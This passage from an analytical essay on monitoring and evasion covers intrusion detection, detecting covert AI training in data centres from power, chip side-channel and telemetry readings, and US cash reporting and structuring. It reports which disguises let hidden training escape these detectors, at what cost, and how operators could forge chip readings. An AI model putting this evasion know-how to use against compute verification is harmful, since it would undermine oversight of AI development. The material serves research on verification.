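Mistakes also matter more here than when an online shop recommends the wrong book, because an analyst has to investigate each false alarm. Attacks are rare, so even a low false alarm rate can produce far more false alarms than real ones, as Stefan Axelsson had shown. The detector only flags unusual traffic, so the analyst still has to find out whether it is harmful. Researchers have trouble measuring these problems because companies seldom share real traffic, for privacy reasons. Most tests therefore use simulated traffic, which tends to be more regular.

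Sommer and Paxson advised researchers to aim each detector at a narrow, well-understood kind of attack and to find out what it was responding to. They considered deliberate evasion of the learning method a less urgent problem, because most attackers look for any weak victim and don't study a particular detector. That was reasonable for ordinary crime, but it applies poorly when an opponent has to get past one specific monitor and has months to prepare.

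### Tests from 2026

Researchers still publish near-perfect results. *From Detection to Response* (2026) reports accuracies of 99.84% and 95.30% on two standard datasets, and takes this as evidence that its system generalises well. But the researchers adjusted the training for each dataset, so while the results show that one design can learn both, they don't show that a detector trained on one network would work on another.

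*An Empirical Evaluation of Validation Practices for Machine Learning-Based Network Intrusion Detection* (Campos, 2026) examined where such figures come from. Researchers commonly shuffle a dataset, train a detector on part of it and test it on the rest. But a single attack can leave thousands of nearly identical records, and shuffling puts some of them in both parts, so the detector is tested on attacks it has, in effect, already seen. Campos first reproduced the usual results this way, then kept each attack's records together and tested detectors only on attacks left out of training.

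The table gives the best F1 score in each test. F1 combines the share of attacks caught with the share of alarms that are real, and a perfect detector scores 1.

| Test | F1 score | Attack records caught | Alarms that were real |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2017 data, shuffled | 0.997 | 99.7% | 99.7% |
| 2017 data, whole attacks left out of training | 0.596 | 47% | 80% |
| Corrected 2017 data, whole attacks left out | 0.949 | 91% | 99% |
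| 2018 data, whole attacks left out | 0.767 | 69% | 87% |
| Trained on 2017 data, tested on 2018 data | 0.776 | 68% | 90% |
| Trained on 2018 data, tested on 2017 data | 0.459 | 40% | 54% |

The fall from 0.997 to 0.596 supports Sommer and Paxson's warning about evaluation. But the score recovered to 0.949 on the corrected dataset, which comes from the same recorded traffic, with better labels and better division into connections. Much of the apparent failure may therefore have been due to bad data. The comparison isn't exact, since Campos kept only successful attacks in the corrected version.

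The experiment also differed from real monitoring in other ways. Campos's detectors learned from examples of attacks as well as normal traffic, which gave them an advantage over pure anomaly detectors. But some of the attacks left out of training used tools the detectors had never encountered, which made the test harder. The simulated attackers were also not trying to adapt to the detector, so even the 0.949 result is weak evidence of how well it would detect an attacker who mimics normal traffic.

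The advice to aim at narrow targets held up fairly well. On the 2018 data, a detector that sorted attacks into many types correctly identified only 0.2% of the records from one type, in which many machines flood a target with traffic. A detector trained to detect only that type caught 68.4% of them, but half of its alarms were false.

Campos also found a detector that did surprisingly well on attacks hidden in the content of web requests, although the data contained no such content. It had probably learned some quirk in how the laboratory produced the attacks. Hakim, Uddin and Anich (2026), in *Cross-Domain Generalization Failure in Lightweight Intrusion Detection Models for IIoT Networks*, measured a quirk of this kind. They trained small detectors on traffic from one industrial network and tested them on two others, where performance fell. The two best detectors relied mainly on port categories,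 which roughly indicate the kind of program the traffic is meant for. The most influential category was 96 times as common in attacks on the training network as in attacks on one of the other networks, and 435 times as common as in attacks on the other. The researchers had replaced exact port numbers with broad categories to prevent such a shortcut, but the detectors still learned one. Some detectors recovered after a little training on data from the new network, but others improved much less.

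Sommer and Paxson's remark that few operators use machine learning is out of date. *Decision-Aware Trust Signal Alignment for SOC Alert Triage* (2026) describes its use as common practice in security operations centres, the offices where analysts watch an organisation's networks. Analysts still have to filter and investigate the alerts, and frequent false alarms wear down their attention. A survey of AI tools for this work, *AI-Driven Security Alert Screening and Alert Fatigue Mitigation in Security Operations Centers* (2026), concludes that "algorithmic progress has outpaced operational validation", so the doubts about how researchers test these methods remain.

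### How long intruders go unnoticed

Dwell time, the number of days between an intruder's entry and discovery, is the usual rough measure of how all these defences perform together in practice. Mandiant, a security company owned by Google, publishes the median for the intrusions it investigates. According to Fixed Intel, the median fell from 146 days in 2015 to 10 in 2023. It then rose to 11 days in 2024 and 14 in 2025, according to *M-Trends 2026* (Kutscher, 2026).

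The long fall in dwell time is an improvement for victims, but better detection probably doesn't explain all of it. Ransomware gangs announce themselves when they demand payment, which ends the dwell time whether or not a detector noticed anything. In 2025 organisations found the first evidence themselves in only 52% of cases, up from 43% a year earlier. The figures also leave out undiscovered intrusions, which are the evaders' greatest successes.

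Intruders who want to stay hidden do so for much longer than the 14-day median. Espionage cases had a median dwell time of 122 days in 2025, as did cases involving North Korean IT workers. Detection within 14 days may also be too slow when the intruder acts quickly. Criminal groups often break in and then hand their access to another group, and the median time before the handover fell from more than eight hours in 2022 to 22 seconds in 2025.

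Mandiant (2026) attributes the recent rise in the median largely to intruders who establish themselves in devices at the edge of a network, such as the routers that connect it to the internet. These devices usually can't run the sensors that companies install on ordinary computers. So as monitors have put sensors on more machines, some evaders have moved to machines without them.

Other attackers stay on well-monitored machines and use what they find there. In February 2024 American security agencies, including the FBI and the National Security Agency, warned that a Chinese state-sponsored group known as Volt Typhoon had broken into the networks of critical infrastructure companies and had kept its access to some of them for at least five years. The group used genuine accounts and administrative tools already on the machines, so much of its activity resembled the work of the victims' own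 technicians. It could mimic normal activity without the elaborate search that Wagner and Soto carried out. A signature detector has little to match because the tools are legitimate, and an anomaly detector has to distinguish an intruder's behavior from an administrator's odd but harmless habits.

Monitors can sometimes make up for a late discovery by searching old records, as seismologists did with the Soviet explosion of 1979. Many companies can't do this because they delete their logs after 90 days. Kutscher reports that intruders using a hidden access program called Brickstorm stayed for nearly 400 days. By the time they were discovered, a company with 90 days of logs had lost the evidence of how they got in and of most of what they had done.

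## Telling training from other work inside a declared data centre

An operator who trains a forbidden model inside a declared data centre has the same advantage as Volt Typhoon's intruders, because the monitor already expects activity there. The building and its chips are on the monitor's list, and a high power draw is normal. If the rules allow a company to serve users but not to train a larger model, the monitor has to tell the two apart, preferably without reading the company's code or data.

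### Why training has a rhythm

In a large training run, thousands of chips each process their share of a batch at the same time. They then exchange results, and none can start the next batch until the slowest has finished. The chips draw more power while computing than while exchanging results, so the whole site's power draw rises and falls about once a second. In published measurements, the computing phase fills 55–80% of each cycle, and power drops by about 30% during the exchange.

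Chips that serve users also work in steps, but they have no shared rhythm. Requests arrive at random, and the software adds new ones and removes finished ones at every step. Groups of chips serving different users aren't synchronised, so their fluctuations partly cancel. The total for 10,000 chips swings about 100 times as much as a single chip if they fluctuate independently, and 10,000 times as much if they rise and fall together. The rhythm should therefore be clearest in large training runs, which regulators care about most.

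### Following the rhythm with one meter

In *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power*, Kimpson, Baker and Graham (2026) designed a detector that needs only a power meter outside the operator's control. They had no recordings from a real facility, so they simulated the power draw of data centres. In each simulation, either a training run or a service for users took up most of the capacity, and a few smaller jobs ran alongside it.

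The rhythm of a real training run drifts because an overheating chip or a congested network link can slow every cycle for seconds to hours. A test for one fixed frequency caught 98% of the simulated runs when the rhythm was steady, but only 23% with moderate drift.

The detector follows the rhythm as it moves, using a method from sonar and from searches for gravitational waves. It divides five minutes of readings into overlapping 16-second frames and measures how strongly the power varies at each frequency in each frame. It then looks for the best path through the frames, with one frequency per frame. A path gains points for frequencies that stand out from the others and loses points for jumping between them:

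score = average over the frames of (prominence − steps moved).

Prominence is the natural logarithm of the ratio between a frequency's strength and the typical strength in its frame. A rhythm eight times as strong as its surroundings scores about 2.1 in a frame where its frequency stays the same, and 1.1 where it moves by one step. Random fluctuations can be strong for a moment, but no slowly moving path can keep following them. In one simulated recording of a site that only served users, the best path scored 0.73, below the alarm threshold of 0.91.

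The detector caught at least 96% of undisguised training, even when the rhythm drifted a great deal, with the alarm threshold set to give false alarms in 1% of five-minute recordings. No detector could have done more than four percentage points better on the same data. The meter has to take at least two readings a second and average each over no more than half a second. With one reading a second, the detection rate fell to 33%. The customer meters that can help a monitor find undeclared sites are too slow for this, because they record only every 15 minutes or every hour.

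### What hiding the rhythm costs

A false alarm rate of 1% sounds low, but a day contains 288 five-minute recordings, so an innocent site would set off about three false alarms a day. Kimpson and colleagues therefore combined the recordings, much as the sequential test for network scans adds up failed connections. Each recording multiplies a running total by

1 / (2√p),

where p is the share of innocent recordings that score at least as high. A score that only 1% of innocent recordings reach multiplies the total by 5, while an unremarkable one, with p at 50%, multiplies it by about 0.7. The alarm goes off when the total passes 1,000, which takes five of the 1% scores in a row. In theory, this keeps the chance of ever raising a false alarm at an innocent site below 0.1%, however long the monitor watches. In 2,000 simulated innocent days, the test raised three.

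The researchers then tried eight kinds of disguise at different strengths, 46 settings in all. In 43 of them, the detector still caught at least 95% of the five-minute recordings. They also devised a more effective disguise, which hid 73% of recordings.

The combined test, with its much stricter limit on false alarms, flagged 44% of these runs within an hour, 75% within six hours and 87% within a day. If each recording had an independent 27% chance of exposing the run, about 98% would have set off an alarm within an hour. But some runs were easy to detect in recording after recording, while others were almost undetectable all day. Watching for longer would add little, because 25 of the 200 simulated runs left so little evidence that this test would probably never flag them.

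In tests with a small language model, disguised training took 93% more computation to reach the same standard, or 81% more after the researchers tuned the training to suit the disguise. A cruder disguise took 267% more, and the combined test detected it within six hours in every simulated run.

With a 93% overhead, an evader who would otherwise need 3,200 H100s to perform 10^25 FLOP in three months would need about 6,200. A company might find that ruinous, but a state might accept it. If algorithms improve as quickly as the estimate quoted earlier, the overhead is equivalent to falling eight or nine months behind. The 93% figure is uncertain for large runs because the test model had only 30 million weights and took roughly 7 × 10^16 FLOP to train, less than a hundred-millionth of the European limit.

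### What a real facility might change

The simulated training follows published measurements of data centres, but the researchers had to build their own model of serving users and haven't compared it with real recordings. If real services are more regular than the simulated ones, the false alarm rate will be higher.

Work other than training may also show some regularity. A company that runs a large set of stored questions through a model overnight may repeat the same computation in step across many chips. Machines set aside for reading users' prompts can do the same under steady load. Even a chip's power controls can produce a slow cycle, which the researchers observed on an Nvidia A100, an older AI chip. A monitor could record these cycles at each site and learn to discount them, but would need access to the equipment.

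The detector also can't distinguish a permitted training run from a forbidden one. A site may be allowed to fine-tune models or train small ones, but those jobs have rhythms too, and the rhythm doesn't show how much computation a job uses. Some data centres may install equipment to smooth their power draw, because large swings cause problems for the electricity grid. The monitor would then have to put the meter between that equipment and the chips.

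### Closer to the chip

Sensors near a chip can pick up details that a meter for the whole site would miss. Gargiulo and Kulp (2026), in *Workload Identification with Physical Side Channels for AI Governance*, clamped a probe around the power cables of one Nvidia H200 AI chip and measured the current ten million times a second. They made 930 five-second recordings of 17 language models and 25 non-AI programs. Their classifier first separates AI from other computing, and then training from serving users. It was right 97% of the time on models it had not learned from. The clearest sign of training was a drop in power when the software adjusted the model's weights, because that step mostly moves data in and out of memory, which draws less power than calculating.

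They also recorded four kinds of disguise and tested the classifier on each after it had learned from the other three. It caught at least 99% of training under three of the disguises, but only 48–88% under the hardest, depending on the model. Adding a rule that checks for the weight adjustment raised this to at least 98%, but the researchers wrote the rule for that disguise, so the result is weaker evidence of how well the rule would handle a new disguise. The disguises slowed training by 28–69%, so the same amount of training would take about 1.4 to 3.3 times as long.

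Rahman and Tajdari (2026), in *Detecting Hidden ML Training With Zero-Overhead Telemetry*, tried to detect training from once-a-second readings that Nvidia chips already provide, such as power, temperature and memory use. They collected about 1,400 runs on nine models of chip. Their classifier was right 98.2% of the time and wrongly flagged about 3% of other work as training. When they tested it on a model of chip left out of the data used to build it, accuracy was above 99%.

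If 100 of the 10,000 chips at a large site were secretly being used for training, the classifier would flag about 99 of them. With a 3% false-positive rate, it would also flag about 300 chips doing other work, so only a quarter of the alarms would be real. The errors probably cluster in particular kinds of work, which would make them easier to investigate but also more likely to recur.

Rahman and Tajdari then alternated between inventing disguises and retraining the classifier, for five rounds. Each time, the classifier learned to catch every disguise it had examples of, but did worse on new ones. In the last round, the evader could study the classifier's inner workings, and some disguises escaped detection 94% of the time before the classifier was retrained. After retraining on some of that round's disguises, the classifier caught 43–87% of the training hidden by the others.

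It did much better when training ran on several chips, catching at least 99.6% even when the training was disguised in new ways. This result is encouraging because a run large enough to matter needs many chips, but the largest test used only eight.

| | Meter for the whole site | Probe on a chip's power cables | Readings from the chip itself |
|---|---|---|---|
| Study | Kimpson and colleagues | Gargiulo and Kulp | Rahman and Tajdari |
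| Evidence | Simulated data centres | One real chip | Up to eight real chips |
| Without disguise | At least 96% of training caught | 97% of all work classified correctly | 98.2% of all work classified correctly |
| Hardest disguise | 27% caught in five minutes, 87% in a day | 48–88% caught, or at least 98% with the extra rule | 43–87% caught |
| What the monitor needs | A secure meter | Access to each chip's cables | Readings the operator can't forge |

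The percentages aren't directly comparable because the studies used different disguises and recording lengths. None of the three tested a real training run on thousands of chips.

The last row of the table may matter more than the detection rates, because software under the operator's control collects the chip's readings, and an operator could replace them with readings from permitted work. No classifier, however accurate, could correct for that. Rahman and Tajdari say their results hold only if the hardware protects the readings from tampering, and that protection has yet to be developed. The problem is smaller when the evader rents the chips and doesn't control the machine. A monitoring authority could avoid the problem by using its own probe, but Gargiulo and Kulp expect that it would need physical access to the hardware and probably a continuous presence at the site.

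Teaching a classifier about disguises can also make it mislabel honest work as training. Kimpson (2026), in *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current*, tested Gargiulo and Kulp's classifiers on new recordings from a similar set-up. The version taught about disguises caught all three runs in one group of hidden training, but it also labelled every recording of a chip reading users' prompts as training. The version not taught about disguises made that mistake only 2.4% of the time, but missed one of the three hidden runs.

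The difference between training and other work may fade. Ansari notes that models now do more computation while answering, and that fine-tuning is becoming more powerful. If the two kinds of work grow more alike, a classifier will have more trouble telling them apart, and a rule that restricts only training will cover less of the work that matters.

### Making the operator account for everything

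These classifiers have to recognise training under any disguise, including ones nobody has thought of yet. Intrusion detectors have the same problem, made worse because network owners rarely know everything that counts as normal on their networks. A compute agreement could make detection easier by requiring the operator to declare all the work its chips do. Any mismatch with the declaration would then be a reason to investigate, whether or not the work looked like training. Mimicry would also be harder, because forbidden work would have to resemble the work declared for those chips at that time.

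Kimpson tested a simple version on one H200 with a small model. The detector learned only from recordings of declared work (reading prompts, generating answers and sitting idle), with no examples of training. On the test day it detected all 188 episodes of training hidden among declared work, typically within three seconds, and raised one false alarm in 8.8 hours.

The chip was busy for only about half an hour of those 8.8 hours, so the test shows little about false alarms at a busy site. The disguises weren't designed to beat this detector, and they didn't include the hardest one from the two earlier studies. The detector also depends heavily on its reference recordings. When Kimpson left idle time out of them, the alarm was on for 99.97% of the time the chip sat idle, which is a nuisance but one the monitor would notice.

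The opposite failure is more dangerous. If some training gets into the reference recordings, the detector can treat it as normal and miss hidden training, without raising any extra alarms on declared work. Kimpson advises the monitor to supervise the recordings and to test the detector from time to time with work that should set it off. The test work has to be hard enough to detect, because in one experiment a detector with contaminated reference recordings still flagged more than 99% of ordinary training but missed a hidden run that looked more like the declared work.

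References also go out of date. One recorded over a few minutes on a single day flagged 29% of the same kind of work on other days, so the monitor should record each reference over several days. An operator that serves many models would need a reference for every kind of work it declares, and Kimpson did not measure how quickly the effort grows as the kinds of work increase.

### Checking the total against the power bill

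A monitor can also compare the total amount of computation with the declaration, which Baker and colleagues call compute accounting. They list the signs of a large undeclared job: the declared work takes longer than it should, the chips use more power than that work requires, or the chips' physical traces don't match it.

It is hard to work out how many operations a site ran from its energy use, because the energy per operation varies with the precision of the numbers, the data and the chip's clock speed, among other things. Suppose a site declares 100 operations, and an honest operation can use anywhere from 1 to 2 units of energy. A reading of 200 units could come from 100 operations at 2 units each, or from 100 declared and 100 undeclared operations at 1 unit each. If the monitor reruns some of the declared work and finds that it uses between 1 and 1.05 units per operation, an honest site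 can use at most 105 units, so the operator can hide at most five operations without exceeding that limit.

In *Can Power Draw Constrain Covert Compute?*, Kimpson, Baker and Graham (2026) measured these ranges on A100s. They express the result as the largest amount of hidden computation that the meter can't rule out, divided by the most declared work the machine could do in the same time.

| What the monitor knows | Hidden computation it can't rule out |
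|---|---|
| Energy use and the declared number format | 1.16 |
| Also the energy cost of the declared work, from rerunning it at a known clock speed | 0.34 |
| Also that any hidden work is of a realistic, measured kind and that the chip stays warm | 0.059 |

The first figure is above 1 because hidden operations can be a faster kind than the declared ones. All three are worst cases that a real evader may not be able to reach. In an experiment, the researchers hid 0.41 without using more energy than honest work could explain, so the true limit for the first row lies between 0.41 and 1.16. Anywhere in that range, a power meter alone is a weak check on how much computation took place.

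Rerunning the work helps a great deal, but only if the monitor knows the clock speed. Otherwise the limit stays at about 1, and monitors have no deployable way yet to observe the clock without trusting the operator. Kimpson and colleagues suggest that an antenna beside the rack might work. Even the best figure, 0.059, leaves a gap at a large site. If it also held for H100s, a site with 10,000 of them could hide 10^24 FLOP, the treaty draft's limit, in about 20 days.

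### Recording the links and rerunning samples

The calculation above assumes that the declared work took place, which a power meter cannot confirm. Cankaya's *A System Overview for Near-Term, Low-Trust AI Compute Verification* proposes a system that rival states could use to check this.

Devices on the data centre's network links copy the traffic and turn each stretch into a hash, a short code that would almost certainly change if the data did. Only the hashes go to the monitor. The operator keeps the original data and a log of the work each stretch belongs to. Later, the monitor picks hashes at random, and the operator has to produce the matching data inside a sealed room at the site. Computers there check the data against the hashes, rerun the declared computation and compare the results. Normally, only the verdict leaves the room.

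The operator can't rewrite the records afterwards, because the monitor already has their hashes, and can't predict which records the monitor will pick. Missing data counts as a failed check.

Random sampling limits how much work the monitor has to rerun. The formula for random visits to factories also applies here. If 1% of the records are false, 300 samples have a 95% chance of including at least one false record. If only 0.1% are false, the same chance requires about 3,000 samples. This assumes that the rerun exposes every false record it covers. Baker and colleagues warn that an operator might be able to fake results that pass a simple rerun, so the monitor would need further tests. A mismatch would not prove cheating, because tiny rounding differences can change a model's output even when the work is honest.

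What recording devices can reveal depends on where they sit. In *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors*, Cankaya, Kryś and colleagues (2026) propose putting them on every link between the data centre and the outside world. This wouldn't directly prevent a hidden training run, but it would make it hard to get the finished model out unnoticed. To check the training itself, the monitor would have to record the much faster links between the chips, or treat the whole cluster as one sealed unit and rerun samples of what it did. According to Baker and colleagues, recording all traffic between chips would require changes to some of the most advanced hardware in the data centre.

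### Access and readiness

All of this requires far more access than using satellites or electricity records. In Cankaya's design, guards or sensors watch the building continuously, and the monitor knows who enters and which equipment they touch. Inspectors take randomly chosen components away to examine. Each side needs computers it trusts in the sealed room, but it doesn't have to trust the other side's, because their results must agree before anything leaves. Both sides can watch the outgoing signal through glass splitters, which are simple enough to inspect under a microscope. Baker and colleagues think precise accounting may require a sensor or recording device for every chip, which would mean millions of them. One per rack would be cheaper but less accurate.

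Some of the parts already exist. The Frankfurt stock exchange uses 60 devices to copy and time-stamp its network traffic, and about 100 American telecommunications providers have equipment that copies traffic for lawful interception. But neither the exchange nor the providers have to assume that a hostile government made the equipment or is trying to deceive it. Arms control researchers have spent three decades trying to build electronics that two rival states could both trust, and Cankaya writes that they succeeded only with extremely simple chips.

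Nobody has yet built the whole system. Cankaya and colleagues estimate that a small team could build a demonstration version of their recording device in a few months, but other equipment would have to do the rerunning. Cankaya's overview of the full system is a working draft, and Cankaya asks experts to point out mistakes in it. It doesn't resolve basic questions, such as how to install the devices securely and how to power them. Baker and colleagues expect methods based on external devices to suit rules that can tolerate a small share of undeclared computing.

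An evader could also build a replica of the system and practise on it in secret. But a failed attempt at the real site would be hard to repeat, because the monitor knows whose data centre it is.

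## Money laundering: payments split to stay under reporting limits

Money launderers know the exact American threshold for reporting cash, because the Treasury published it in 1972 and has never changed it, whereas an evader planning a small nuclear test has to guess what seismic stations can detect. Launderers can stay below the threshold by splitting their cash into smaller payments, so lawmakers and banks have had to find other ways of catching people who never exceed it.

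### The $10,000 rule

Banks, casinos and money services businesses, such as money-transfer shops and cheque cashers, must file a currency transaction report when a customer pays in or withdraws more than $10,000 in cash in one day. The report identifies the person who made the transaction and anyone they were acting for. It goes to the Financial Crimes Enforcement Network (FinCEN), a Treasury bureau that lets investigators search the reports. A report does not imply suspicion of a crime, and the businesses that appear most often are grocery shops, restaurants and petrol stations.

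*Currency Transaction Reports* (2024), an audit by the US Government Accountability Office, shows that $10,000 in 1972 was worth about $72,880 in 2023 dollars. Inflation has therefore cut the $10,000 reporting limit to about a seventh of its original value. If the Treasury had raised the limit with inflation, banks and other businesses would have filed at least 90% fewer reports in every year since 2014.

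The limit was still $10,000 in late 2026, although many people want to raise it. A Senate bill would set it at $30,000 (ABA Banking Journal, *Senators propose raising BSA reporting thresholds*, 2025). FinCEN's director told Congress in July 2026 that officials might raise it (Roland, *US FinCEN chief pressed by lawmakers of both parties*, 2026). Another idea, from September, is to consider how long a bank has known the customer (PYMNTS, *Treasury Rethinks AML Rules for Banks That Know Their Customers*, 2026).

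Structuring means splitting a sum into payments small enough that none requires a report. The full amount still passes through the financial system undisguised, so a monitor who can link the payments will find the total.

### Adding up the parts

In 1987 the Treasury began requiring banks to combine cash transactions made on the same business day if they know the transactions are by or for the same person. A bank adds up cash paid in and cash taken out separately, and must file a report if either total exceeds $10,000. The rule covers transactions at different branches and cash machines, so three deposits of $4,000 at three branches count as one deposit of $12,000.

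The words "if a bank knows" limit what this rule can achieve. As with the hypothetical sensor in the first section, adding up payments helps only if the monitor knows which ones belong together. Banks often can't tell, since an employee or relative may bring in the cash. GAO found that banks interpret the rule differently, with some recording who carries the cash for every transaction and others only for those above the limit.

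Adding more payments to a report doesn't always make it more useful. One bank described reports that named more than 750 people and businesses, and investigators told GAO that very large reports can mix unrelated payments and make the money harder to trace.

### Ratzlaf and the crime of splitting

The second response came in 1986, when Congress made structuring itself a crime, whether or not the money came from another crime. Prosecutors therefore don't have to prove where the cash came from, which is the hardest part of many laundering cases.

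*Ratzlaf v. United States* (1994) limited who could be convicted of the new crime. Waldemar Ratzlaf owed a casino in Reno $160,000 from blackjack. He came back with $100,000 in cash, learned that the casino would have to report it, and then bought bank cheques in amounts below the limit. A jury convicted him, but the Supreme Court overturned the conviction by five votes to four. The law at the time punished people who broke the rule "willfully", and the majority held that prosecutors therefore had to prove Ratzlaf knew structuring was illegal, not just that he knew about the reports and wanted to avoid them. Justice Ginsburg wrote that people might avoid a report for reasons that are not obviously wicked, such as keeping a former spouse from finding out about their wealth.

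The ruling would have protected most evaders who kept quiet about what they knew of the law. Congress removed the requirement within nine months, so prosecutors no longer have to prove that a person knew that splitting the money was a crime. They must still prove that the person split it to avoid a report, so a shopkeeper who deposits $9,000 a day because that is what the shop takes in has done nothing wrong.

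The stricter law also caught people with legally earned money. In 2017 the Treasury's inspector general for tax administration examined a sample of cases in which the Internal Revenue Service (IRS) had seized money for structuring. The money appeared to be legal in about nine in ten of the cases where its source was clear. Congress responded in 2019 by limiting such seizures to money that came from a crime or was split to conceal one. Punishing the attempt to avoid reporting makes a monitor's job easier, but many of the people punished may have committed no other offense.

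### Reports that depend on judgement

Since the 1990s, banks have also had to file suspicious activity reports. The minimum is generally $5,000 for banks and $2,000 for money services businesses, but it applies to the suspicious activity as a whole, which can extend over many days. A bank may also report smaller amounts voluntarily. Evaders can't calculate what will make a bank suspicious the way they can calculate whether a payment will trigger a cash report.

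The law specifically requires banks to report suspected structuring. The statistical basis for such a report is that honest customers' payments should not cluster just below a legal limit. Suppose that one in 20 of an ordinary shop's deposits falls in a narrow band below the limit, and that deposits are independent. The chance that at least five of the next ten fall in that band is about 1 in 16,000. A bank that sees this has good reason to look more closely.

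But deposits aren't independent. A shop with steady takings can make deposits in the same band every day, and would fail this test every time. Even if the calculation were right, about 700 honest businesses would fail by chance in every round of ten deposits, because cash reports name nearly 11 million business customers a year. The bank needs to know something about the customer's business to interpret the result.

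Innocent people also split payments on purpose. Many bank representatives told GAO that when they ask for personal details, some customers cancel a large transaction or split it. The bank must then file a suspicious activity report, which contains more information about the customer than the cash report would have.

Investigators value the cash reporting limit partly because criminals react to it. Officials at most of the agencies GAO interviewed said criminals know about the limit and change their behaviour to avoid it, and many added that this makes the criminals easier to catch in other ways. One Homeland Security agency objected to raising the limit, saying it would become harder to prove that a suspect knew what the limit was.

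The evader also gets little feedback, because the law forbids a bank from telling a customer that it has filed a suspicious activity report. Someone who has split payments for a year without trouble may have escaped notice, or the bank may have filed several reports that no investigator has opened yet. By contrast, a network intruder with a copy of the detector can test an attack until it works.

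### What happens to 26 million reports a year

Businesses filed 21.5 million cash reports and 4.8 million suspicious activity reports in the 2025 fiscal year, according to FinCEN's *Year in Review for Fiscal Year 2025* (2026). The most recent figures for structuring are older. GAO cites more than 500,000 structuring reports for 2023 involving payments below the cash limit, or roughly one in nine suspicious activity reports. It also cites more than 900,000 "structuring activities" a year, but a single report can list several. Neither figure measures how many of the customers were guilty.

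Investigators open very few of the cash reports. By the end of fiscal year 2023, they had used FinCEN's own search system to open about 5.4% of the 167 million reports filed in fiscal years 2014 to 2023. Some agencies download the reports and search them on their own computers. Counting both kinds of access, GAO found that investigators opened less than 3% of those 167 million reports during 2023.

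These figures only roughly measure how much investigators use the reports. An investigator who downloads a batch of 5,000 may read none of them, while another may learn enough from a list of search results without opening any. FinCEN counts almost 64 million searches of its data in 2025, but that total is also a poor measure of how many were useful.

Some reports attract much more interest than others.

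| Who filed the cash report | Reports filed, 2019–2023 | Share opened in 2023 |
|---|---|---|
| Banks and credit unions | 77.8 million | 2.7% |
| Casinos | 8.3 million | 4.3% |
| Money services businesses | 3.0 million | 9.8% |

The table leaves out the FBI, which couldn't supply data that GAO could combine with the rest.

The IRS's *Bank Secrecy Act (BSA) Metrics FY25* (2026) states that 11.7% of the criminal investigations the agency opened in fiscal year 2025 began with a report filed under the financial reporting laws. Of those, 89.3% began with a suspicious activity report and 9.2% with a cash report. Because more than four times as many cash reports are filed, each suspicious activity report was roughly 40 times as likely to start an investigation. Between 2020 and 2022, only about 35 IRS cases a year started from cash reports, or one for every half a million filed.

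Most cash reports are more useful once investigators already have a name. In 2025, two-thirds of the IRS's new investigations had a main suspect who appeared in at least one cash report. But people who run cash businesses would appear in these reports anyway, so this doesn't show that the reports mattered. In GAO's survey, 91% of law enforcement agencies called cash reports important, but 64% said they could have worked about as efficiently with suspicious activity reports instead.

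GAO recommended reducing the number of unused reports, perhaps by raising the limit. A limit of $20,000 would have eliminated 65% of the cash reports filed in 2023. The IRS objects that this would remove reports it needs. In around 70% of its investigations that began with a cash report alone, the main suspect had at least one report of combined transactions totaling less than $20,000. The objection is reasonable, but it concerns a few dozen cases a year, and some of those suspects probably appeared in other reports too.

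### How much laundered money is caught

Nobody knows what share of structuring banks detect, because nobody has counted the cases they miss. People instead quote estimates of how much criminal money authorities seize. A 2011 study for the United Nations Office on Drugs and Crime estimated that criminals laundered about $1.6 trillion in 2009, and that authorities worldwide seized or froze less than 1% of such money, probably about 0.2%. Europol, the EU's police agency, later estimated that European authorities froze about 2.2% of criminal proceeds and permanently confiscated 1.1%.

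Both parts of such a ratio are unreliable. The UN study relied largely on earlier estimates, and its range for laundered money ran from 2.1% to 4% of world output, so the same seizures could be almost twice as large a share at the low end as at the high end. The amount seized depends on what one counts. IRS cases with at least one financial report on the main suspect led to average seizures of $799 million in fiscal years 2023 to 2025, but the government permanently took only $454 million. Even when a report exists, it may not have led to the money, because police also find cash by searching cars and houses.

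Even a perfect estimate of the money seized would not give the evader's chance of being caught. Suppose someone launders $1 million a month for ten years before police arrest him and seize the last month's money. They have caught him but recovered less than 1% of what he laundered. If the chance of being caught were 0.2%, the deterrence formula from earlier would require a penalty about 500 times the gain. The low seizure figures are good evidence that criminals keep most of their money, but they don't measure how many launderers eventually go to prison.

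The 98% conviction rate that the IRS reports for cases involving these records has the opposite defect. It covers only cases that investigators thought strong enough to recommend for prosecution, so it leaves out the evaders they never found.

### A $200 limit on the Mexican border

A monitor could respond to structuring by lowering the limit, so that an evader has to split the money into many more parts. In March 2025, FinCEN did this in 30 ZIP codes in California and Texas to target Mexican drug cartels. Money services businesses there had to report cash transactions above $200, instead of the normal $10,000.

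Businesses challenged the order, and a federal court temporarily blocked it, according to ABA Banking Journal's *FinCEN releases new southwest border geographic targeting order* (2025). Injunctions still protected some of them from enforcement in autumn 2025, according to *Deadline Quickly Approaching for Newly Covered MSBs To Comply* (2025), a guide by the law firm Greenberg Traurig. In September 2025, FinCEN raised the reporting limit to $1,000 and gave businesses longer to file. The official reason, quoted in *FinCEN Expands Southwest Border GTO, Raises Reporting Threshold*, was to reduce the "burden on legitimate businesses".

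FinCEN has kept the $1,000 limit but changed the area it covers. A March 2026 order extended it (Money Laundering News, *FinCEN Issues Expanded Southwest Border Geographic Targeting Order*, 2026). The current order runs until 1 March 2027 and covers parts of eight counties in Texas and New Mexico (Orrick, *FinCEN reissues geographic targeting order for money services businesses along southwest border*, 2026).

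The order is better evidence about cost than about results. FinCEN estimates that a normal cash report takes about eight minutes, and GAO calculated from FinCEN's figures that each report costs about $3.40. Several banks gave GAO estimates between $10 and $81. A small shop that sends customers' wages to their families might only occasionally handle a cash payment above $10,000, but it handles payments above $200 all day, and for each one it must check and record the customer's identity.

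Nationally, doubling the $10,000 limit would remove 65% of reports. If payments just below the limit followed the same pattern, halving it would almost triple the number of reports, to about 60 million a year. A $200 limit is far below any for which GAO has published data.

FinCEN chose a promising group of businesses, since investigators open reports from them more than three times as often as reports from banks. But that figure comes from transactions above $10,000 and may not hold for a $300 transfer. FinCEN's review of 2025 mentions the border order as a topic of meetings with businesses but doesn't give the number of reports or cases that resulted from the order. Officials have renewed the order repeatedly, which shows that they think it worthwhile but doesn't measure its results.

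A lower limit in one area also leaves the ordinary limit in force in neighboring areas. Applying the lower limit everywhere would close that gap but cost far more, and recent policy has mostly moved away from lower limits. In November 2026, FinCEN and the Federal Reserve withdrew a plan to lower a record-keeping limit for some international transfers from $3,000 to $250, according to EconoTimes' *FinCEN and Fed Withdraw $250 Cross-Border Transfer Proposal*.

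### Cash that mixes and records that last

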